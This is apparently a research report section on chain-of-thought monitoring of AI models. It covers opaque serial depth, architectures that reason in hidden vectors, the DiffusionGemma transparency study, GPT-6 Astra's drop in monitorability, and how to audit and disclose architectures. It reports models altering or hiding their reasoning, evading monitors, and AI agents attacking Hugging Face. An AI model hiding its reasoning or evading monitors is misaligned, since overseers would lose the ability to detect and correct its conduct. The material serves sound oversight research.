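Working out a circuit takes months, but developers have a faster way to learn how a model reached an answer. Most leading models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can detect properties of its behaviour, such as an intention to cheat, from what it writes and does. Companies also run monitors, usually other language models, that scan the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The policy expert Peter Wildeford noted that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*).

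Most of the hybrids and machine-found layers described so far generate text one token at a time, as a transformer does, so this kind of monitoring still applies to them. The risk comes from designs that can reason at length without generating any text.

### Why models reason in text

Information in a transformer can move up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can't move back down. If a 32-layer model works out an intermediate result in layer 30, layers 31 and 32 can use it, but layer 5 can't, even when the model processes the next token. To use the result in layer 5, the model has to write it down as a token, which then enters the network at the bottom. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore extend the longest chain of steps from 32 layers to 32,000.

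*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's written reasoning to working memory and gives two reasons why a model may reason in text. The task may need more steps than one pass through the layers allows, or the model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it could manage without. Monitoring is more dependable in the first case, because a tendency can disappear. People can usually understand the text because the model learned to write from human language.

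A monitor that reads the chain of thought may still miss things. Korbak and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating reasoning happens inside the model's layers, and that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning.

### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose comparing architectures by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a state that people can read. This measure is more exact than counting layers, because designs differ in what a layer does.

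To calculate it, they break the network into elementary operations with at most two inputs and count the steps along the longest path between readable points. Operations that can run side by side count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, since two pairs can be added at once, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Their example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output:

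- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies (1 step), adds four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), which takes 4.
- The output layer multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), which takes 3.

The depth is 9. Strictly, depth means the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit for a large network, so published figures are upper bounds. For the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At 32,768 tokens the bound is 4,490, and doubling the number of tokens adds only 8 steps.

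An older recurrent network such as the LSTM is much worse by this measure, because each update has to wait for the one before, so the hidden path can run through the entire text. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet are also recurrent, but their updates are linear, and two linear updates in a row amount to a single one:

h ← a₁h + u₁, then h ← a₂h + u₂, is the same as h ← a₁a₂h + (a₂u₁ + u₂)

A circuit can therefore combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 131,072 tokens, this takes 17 rounds instead of 131,072 steps. Each round takes longer in a DeltaNet, because a₁ and a₂ are matrices.

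*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes both designs as moderate increases in depth over a transformer. It reports that Kimi K3, which is mostly linear attention, has significantly more depth per layer than ordinary transformers, and describes this as somewhat concerning. But the increase is small compared with what other designs can add. Most of the components that language-model agents have invented so far are forms of linear attention, so they should also add only a moderate amount of depth as long as their memory updates stay linear.

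### Designs that bypass the written step

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. A model like Llama 3 8B produces that token from a vector of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes this compression into words as a long-acknowledged bottleneck. The obvious way to remove it is to send the vector itself back to the first layer.

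COCONUT, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, does this. During its reasoning phase the model produces no words, only a series of vectors, each of which becomes the next input. The opaque serial depth is then the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of one pass through a standard transformer as roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

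where L is the number of layers, d the length of the token vector and S the number of tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. For Llama 3 8B at 131,072 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. A thousand steps of vector reasoning would raise it to about 2.6 million. (They count steps slightly differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

Looped transformers, such as the one Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, run the same layers several times before producing each token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, but looped models can run many more loops than that. If all the loops share one KV cache, the first loop for a new token can read what the last loop stored for the previous token. Hidden results can then pass back to earlier layers of the network, so the depth grows with every token.

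Text diffusion models produce a whole block of text at once and revise it repeatedly. Some pass only words from one revision to the next, while others also pass vectors.

| Design | What returns to the first layer | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | Words | One pass |
| Mamba or DeltaNet with written reasoning | Words | Moderately more than one pass |
| Looped layers, k loops | Vectors, until the next word | About k passes |
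| Looped layers with a shared cache | Words and cached vectors | Grows with the number of tokens |
| Reasoning in vectors, n steps | Vectors | n passes |
| Text diffusion that passes only words | Words | About one pass |
| Text diffusion that also passes vectors, n steps | Words and vectors | Up to n passes |
| Memory of vectors kept between conversations | Stored vectors | No fixed limit |

These figures depend on what counts as readable, and researchers disagree on that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use a given state to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering what training encouraged that state to contain. Sheffield and colleagues apply a fixed rule. They count an output as readable only if the model learned to produce it from material people can understand, and developers haven't added outputs without a human meaning or retrained the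 model to use its words as a code for something else.

This rule lets researchers judge a design before training it, but it ignores whether the text turns out to be legible. It can also raise false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high depth because of a long series of very small calculations, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this result as a flaw in their definition.

### How Google DeepMind examined DiffusionGemma

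In June 2026, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, published the most thorough study so far of whether a departure from ordinary text generation hides a model's reasoning. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model based on a Gemma 4 transformer with 26 billion weights. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens:

1. The software fills the block with random tokens.
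2. The network processes the whole block, with attention running in both directions, and gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The software samples a token for each position. It keeps those the network was confident about and replaces the others with new random tokens.
4. It also averages the vectors of all the tokens at each position, weighted by their probabilities, and passes these averages to the next step along with the tokens.
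5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 48 times, though 12 to 16 are usually enough, and then starts the next block.

For example, if a position has a 60% probability of "cat", 30% of "dog" and 10% of "fox", the average is 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog" plus 0.1 times the vector for "fox". The next step therefore receives more information than the single word someone would see in the block.

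Engels and colleagues first calculated a bound on each model's opaque serial depth. For the ordinary Gemma 4 model, the bound is 21,235. If nobody can read the averaged vectors in DiffusionGemma, its hidden path runs through all 48 steps and the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. If people can read them, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. Based on the two DiffusionGemma bounds, each step adds about 12,400, so a typical run of 16 steps would have about ten times the depth of Gemma 4 if the vectors were unreadable.

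To test whether the vectors can be read, the experimenters restricted each average to the eight most probable tokens at that position and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% worked equally well. So the model needs only a short list of candidate words from each vector.

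The words on that list might still stand for something other than their usual meaning. To check this, Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 real user prompts and compared the candidates with the finished text. They counted a candidate as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a final token within ten positions of its own. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the candidates were explained even in the first steps. Most were early guesses at the answer. The lists of eight contained many unexplained words in late steps, when the model was already sure of one word and the other seven were probably noise. Engels and colleagues still treat these unexplained words as a concern because they can't rule out that some carry hidden reasoning.

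They then tested monitorability directly. In one kind of test, they changed the prompt in a way that affected the model's behaviour, and a monitor had to infer the change from the model's output. In another, a problem could be solved only by one of a few known methods, and the monitor had to find evidence of the one the model used. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 got similar results. DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter, which normally makes monitoring harder, so its result is somewhat better than it looks. But most answers took many blocks, which the model writes in order like any other language model, so the tests provide less evidence about reasoning inside a single block.

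How an answer forms inside a block was harder to follow. The model was asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning. After four steps, its leading candidate was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. A reader of the finished text would see a correct answer followed by its justification, and couldn't tell that the model had settled on the answer last.

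In a second example, the model had to continue a series of numbers in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so a digit the reasoning needed did not appear in the final output. The model can also keep two versions of a sentence at once, although the only cases Engels and colleagues found differed in spacing and not in meaning. A developer can save and inspect the intermediate steps, but reading them takes more work than reading a chain of thought from start to finish.

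Engels and colleagues warn against applying their result to other models. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors by averaging the vectors of real words, which makes them more likely to be readable. A different design, such as COCONUT's, which passes on the final vector without averaging, might produce vectors that can't be read this way. A lot of training that rewards only correct final answers might do the same.

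Sheffield and colleagues still assign DiffusionGemma a high depth, because their rule doesn't take such experiments into account. They doubt that reading internal states can fully replace reading a chain of thought, and expect it to work less well in larger models. No experiment has settled this. The DiffusionGemma study at least shows that the question can be tested for a particular model. If the vectors had carried essential hidden information, limiting them to a few words should have lowered the scores.

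### Comparing written and hidden reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared written reasoning with reasoning in vectors. The researchers gave mathematics problems and common-sense questions to versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model that reasoned in text, in vectors or not at all. Some prompts included a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably 1,020. A monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The hints were always correct, so a right answer alone didn't show whether the hint had changed it. Few of the models relied on hints consistently, so the researchers trained them to do so.

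A probe on the model's internal values as it gave its answer was the most consistent monitor, and it worked for all kinds of reasoning. Reading the written reasoning worked as well as the probe in mathematics, where the steps might lead to one number while the answer gave another. It worked less well on common-sense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer. For models that reasoned in vectors, translating the vectors into text and training a monitor on the translations closed the gap in mathematics but not on common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written.

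This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about large models that reason for thousands of steps. The probe also learned from labelled examples of exactly the behaviour it had to detect, which a company might not have. Developers have few examples of serious plots against them and none of kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought of, whereas a chain of thought can reveal a plan that no one was looking for.

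### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers tests of monitorability under ordinary conditions and when the model has a reason to evade a monitor. OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models," as quoted in Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Astra can also do a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought than previous models could.

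Part of the decline was that the chain of thought became less trustworthy. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI instructed its models to alter their written reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. At the highest reasoning settings, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all. But *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra could not yet consistently hide its methods on more complicated problems. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning.

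A press report said that OpenAI's Astra used looped layers in part of its network. OpenAI had not announced a new architecture, and Davies and Bearman note that it has not categorically confirmed that Astra is a looped transformer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, as saying that the use of looped layers, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning readable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

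If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far shallower than a model that reasons for a thousand steps in vectors. Looping could still have contributed to the decline. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, which would make Astra two or three times as deep as those models. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

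Astra alone therefore can't show how much of the decline came from architecture. OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at possible causes and found that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

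Opaque serial depth doesn't reflect most of these causes, because it measures how much hidden computation an architecture allows, and a better-trained model can make more use of the same amount. The decline also seems to be continuing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that a newer version of Astra is better at evading monitors in some tests. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has said that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although its chain of thought remains legible.

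### Would a search choose hidden reasoning?

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider monitorability before adopting a new architecture. An automated search won't account for it unless people include it in the score. A search that scores only performance may favour hidden reasoning, because models that reason in vectors need far fewer steps and looped layers can reduce the computation needed for each prompt. Davies and Bearman see competitive incentives for companies to drop written reasoning, although no leading model is known to have dropped it.

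So far, however, reasoning in vectors hasn't performed especially well. In Ferreira and colleagues' mathematics test, the model that reasoned in writing solved 61.9% of the problems without hints, and the two that reasoned in vectors solved about 56%. On common-sense questions, the vector models did better than the model that reasoned in writing, but a model that didn't reason at all beat all three. Engels and colleagues suggest that models learn to reason in language so thoroughly during pretraining that moving away from it would take a lot more training.

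Reasoning in vectors is also slower to train than reasoning in text. With text, the software has all the tokens in advance and can process them in parallel, but it has to compute vectors one at a time if each depends on the previous one.

The searches described earlier are unlikely to overcome these obstacles, because they score small models on predicting text and answering short questions. Such models rarely reason at length, whether visibly or not, so a design that allowed long hidden reasoning would score little better. Most of these searches also keep the number of layers within limits that people set, and ASI-ARCH stops unusually slow training runs.

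Looped layers seem more likely to come out of a search. They don't need special training in reasoning, and they add computation without adding weights, so a search that rewards small models might favor them. STAR's genomes already let units share weights. If its search could also vary how many times a unit runs, it could produce loops without anyone asking for them.

People could prevent this by setting a limit on depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software calculates an upper bound on an architecture's depth from its code in seconds, before any training, so a search could discard designs that exceed the limit. The limit would reliably exclude something like COCONUT, but it might not have excluded GPT-6 Astra, which according to Pachocki is at most twice as deep as GPT-4.

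## How could a machine-designed architecture be audited before it is used?

A search can enforce a limit on hidden depth automatically, but a company that wants to know what it is adopting would also have to read the design, test it, take it apart and study models trained with it. People have done each of these separately, but there is no standard procedure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could verify or refute. Architectures are easier to check than most things in AI safety, because their code specifies exactly what they compute.

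### From the code to a trained model

An audit would start with the code. A reviewer would list what the layer stores between tokens, which inputs can affect which outputs, and whether any instruction runs only under unusual conditions. Any competent machine-learning engineer can do this if the design is published; otherwise, only the company's staff can. A language model can help, but if it also wrote the layer, it may overlook its own mistakes. Researchers have shown that an architecture can itself carry a hidden flaw that retraining does not remove, so inspecting the training data and the weights can't replace reading the code. A reviewer can still miss an interaction between two harmless-looking instructions, and can't tell from the code how the layer will behave after training.

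The reviewer then tests whether the code computes what its description claims. Suppose an agent describes its layer as a gated delta rule. In the earlier example, where the layer overwrites one of two stored numbers, the two reads should be 5 and 3.5. If the code returns 6.5 and 3.5, the layer lets its memory decay but never corrects it, and the description is wrong. The reviewer also checks for leaks from later tokens at this stage. These tests don't need a trained model, so anyone with the code can run them in minutes.

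Tests on random inputs can miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. If a flaw depends on one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, a million random three-token texts have about a one in two billion chance of including it. Careful reading of the architecture's code is more likely to find the flaw.

To find out which parts matter, the auditor removes them one at a time and retrains the network. ASI-ARCH's small models took about 5.6 GPU hours each to train. Removing each of ten parts in turn, with three runs per version to average out random variation, would take about 170 GPU hours, which is feasible for a university group. Removing each of the 45 possible pairs would take about 760 more.

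These removal tests can miss a part's importance in two ways. During retraining, the remaining parts can learn to perform the missing part's function, so a part that seems unnecessary may still be important when it is present. The result also depends on the benchmark, since a path that contributes nothing on short questions might provide most of the recall on long documents.

A design can look simple on paper and still produce models that nobody can follow, so the auditor also has to study a small trained model. Engels and colleagues divide transparency into two parts. Variable transparency means people can understand the model's intermediate states, and algorithmic transparency means they can use those states to reconstruct how the model reached its output. An auditor could train the new design and a standard transformer on the same text and compare both kinds of transparency in the two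 models. The baseline also has to be similar in other ways, because a raw figure means little on its own. For example, the bound on opaque serial depth is about 35% lower for a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights than for one with 26 billion.

The auditor's tools can also be wrong. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small five-layer language model in which researchers know the true units in advance and can check a tool's findings against them. The vectors that a sparse autoencoder found in one layer had an average similarity of 0.465 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709, so even the better tool recovered the units only approximately. Most of the people who can do this kind of analysis well are specialists at large AI companies, universities and a few firms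 such as Goodfire.

The last step is to repeat the tests at a larger scale. A good result on a small model isn't enough, as Young found with his method for reading the memory of Gated DeltaNet. For models with more than a few billion weights, outside auditors depend on the developer to run the tests or to provide checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Even a full-scale audit covers only one version, so the auditor has to repeat at least part of it whenever the developer changes the design.

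### What an audit costs

If it takes two hours to read a design's code and test it against its description, auditing all 1,773 of ASI-ARCH's candidates would take 3,546 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Auditing only its five finalists would take ten hours. The workload therefore depends almost entirely on how many designs a company adopts or seriously considers, rather than how many its agents try.

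Removal tests also take little computing time if auditors do most of them on small models. Removing ten parts in turn from all five finalists would take about 850 GPU hours, or 4% of the 20,000 that the search used. At the final size of 1.3 billion weights, each run took about 1,300 GPU hours, if computing time in the later stages was proportional to the number of operations. The 30 runs for a single design would then take 39,000 GPU hours, about twice as much as the whole search. It would make more sense to repeat at that size only the two or three removals that made a clear difference in the small models.

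Two hours is too little time to audit a design that has inherited dozens of changes from earlier versions. If a company audits every version it adopts, each audit stays short, because a reviewer who knows the previous version has to check only what is new.

Companies may not spend even this much time on an audit. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and to leave less time for reviewing them, partly because competition pushes companies to move fast. Their report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts.

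### Rewarding readability during the search

An audit after the search can only accept or reject what the search produced. People could also make readability part of the score:

score = performance + λ × readability

The constant λ sets how much performance can be traded for a more readable design. Gupta and colleagues similarly penalised long programs. But a short program can still produce an unreadable network, so the score would need to include a measurement on trained weights.

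Korznikov and colleagues used one such measurement. A language model reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and describes what they have in common. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new texts into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

Their Sparse Transformer has wide feed-forward blocks, with 8,192 neurons each, but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. Making the ordinary transformer just as wide raised its score only to 0.667, so most of the gain came from limiting the number of active neurons. If the sparse design were 2 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, a search would still choose it whenever λ was above 0.02 / 0.261, or about 0.08.

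The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match the prediction quality that the ordinary transformer reached with 1,024, so its feed-forward blocks need eight times as many weights. It must calculate all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight, but can then skip nearly all of the second matrix multiplication, so the blocks need about four times as much computation.

Korznikov and colleagues are fairly optimistic that larger models could be readable too. By their fitted formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires blocks only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error constant. But their models all have five layers and were trained on simple children's stories, so they differ greatly from commercial language models.

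OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead forced most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so people can trace how the model does a simple task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss, but the researchers estimated that their method needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, which is far too much for a commercial model. The two experiments are too different to establish how much making a model readable generally reduces its efficiency. People chose the design in both, so neither shows that a search would find a more efficient readable design.

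A search might also satisfy the measure without making the network any easier to understand. SoLU, a human design from 2022, reduced the average activity of neurons, but its inventors acknowledged that this could hide a neuron's mixed meanings instead of removing them. The description test has similar gaps. It favours texts that activate the neuron strongly, so a neuron could have one clear meaning when strongly active, several others when weakly active, and still score well. The test also covers only feed-forward blocks, so a search could raise the score by moving complicated computation into attention or a recurrent memory.

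Testing designs on a second measure that the search doesn't use would help show whether the search has exploited the first. It probably has if designs improve on the first measure but not the second. Similarly, the gains of ASI-ARCH's finalists shrank on benchmarks that had not guided the search. This check works only as long as nobody uses the second measure to choose between designs.

### What developers let outsiders see

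If a company does the audit itself, everyone else has to take its word for the result. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed that developers regularly disclose five indicators of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, including one about architecture. Outside evaluators, governments and accredited researchers would get access to the raw chain of thought and the relevant specifications of the base architecture, which they could check independently. The specifications matter because a model with looped layers might write out its reasoning without needing to, which could give a monitor false confidence.

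Davies and Bearman also reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclose. They rated all three companies' disclosures on access and architecture as partial. The only indicator that all three reported in full was how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. The proposal doesn't prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers can't train models to pass them, but this makes companies' results harder to compare.

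Anthropic treats architecture as especially sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October 2026 the company gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. That access excluded model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment. METR can publish its findings without approval, although CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that Anthropic can have certain architectural details removed.

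OpenAI's arrangement seems to allow more access to the design itself. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying assessors can receive source code, checkpoints and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor with the source code could begin an architecture audit. But the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and Zvi argues the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

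### What laws and company rules require

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document each model's architecture, number of parameters and key design choices, including the rationale for them. Companies must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Open-source models are exempt from these documentation requirements unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission can also request access to source code when it evaluates a model.

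These duties may reveal little about a machine-designed component. The documentation form in the EU's 2025 code of practice requires only a general description of the architecture, and gives a transformer as an example. DeepSeek calls V4 a transformer despite its compressed attention, so a truthful entry could leave out most of what an auditor needs. The duty to give a rationale is more promising, but a company could truthfully write that the component won an automated search without explaining why it works.

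Some company safety frameworks include thresholds for a model's ability to automate research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "High" threshold for models that help each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. Its "Critical" threshold was fully automated AI research, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

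Thresholds like these concern how capable the agents are and how fast research moves, not whether anyone understands what the agents design. A company well below them could still adopt a component that nobody can explain. It is also hard to establish where a company stands. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion, though this criticism of the argument doesn't mean that the risk was high. Toner and colleagues note that the transparency laws in force by January 2026 did not focus on signs of automated AI research.

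### Trade secrets and the case for disclosure

Companies have better reasons to keep an architecture secret than they do for most other safety information. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, but a new component may fit in a few dozen lines of code, which an evaluator could remember. If a search found a design that cut training costs by a third, one leak could give every competitor the same saving.

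But evaluators without access to the architecture can't read the code, test it against its description or calculate its hidden depth. They can only study the trained model's behaviour and whatever internal values the company lets them see. Davies and Bearman also argue that most developers seem to value readable reasoning, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it unless it knows that its rivals are doing the same. Shared disclosure would provide that assurance. They concede that bad publicity may not be enough, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability and released the model anyway.

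Some proposals would have developers disclose measurements rather than designs. Davies and Bearman report that Greenblatt and others suggested in September 2026 that developers publish externally verified figures for opaque serial depth, along with a policy on which architectures could make models harder to monitor and what evidence would rule this out. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, want developers that move away from written reasoning to show that monitoring still works as well as before. This would put the burden of proof on the developer before it uses the new architecture.

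Secure hardware could reduce the conflict further. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which the auditing organisation AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini without seeing its weights, while Google never saw the test questions. Both sides first approved the code, and then the encrypted questions and weights went into a protected part of Google's computers. A program that calculates depth could presumably run on a secret architecture in the same way and release only the result. This wouldn't work for a human review of the architecture's code, because the reviewer has to see it.

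*Plan A*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes much further. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that everyone would be able to see anything one AI researcher can see, including architecture designs, and run the same experiments. Outsiders could then audit every design, and no company would be put at a disadvantage by disclosing its designs, because its rivals would have to disclose theirs too. But the plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to regulate advanced AI together, and a company that opened its designs before such an agreement would reveal them to rivals that could keep their own secret.
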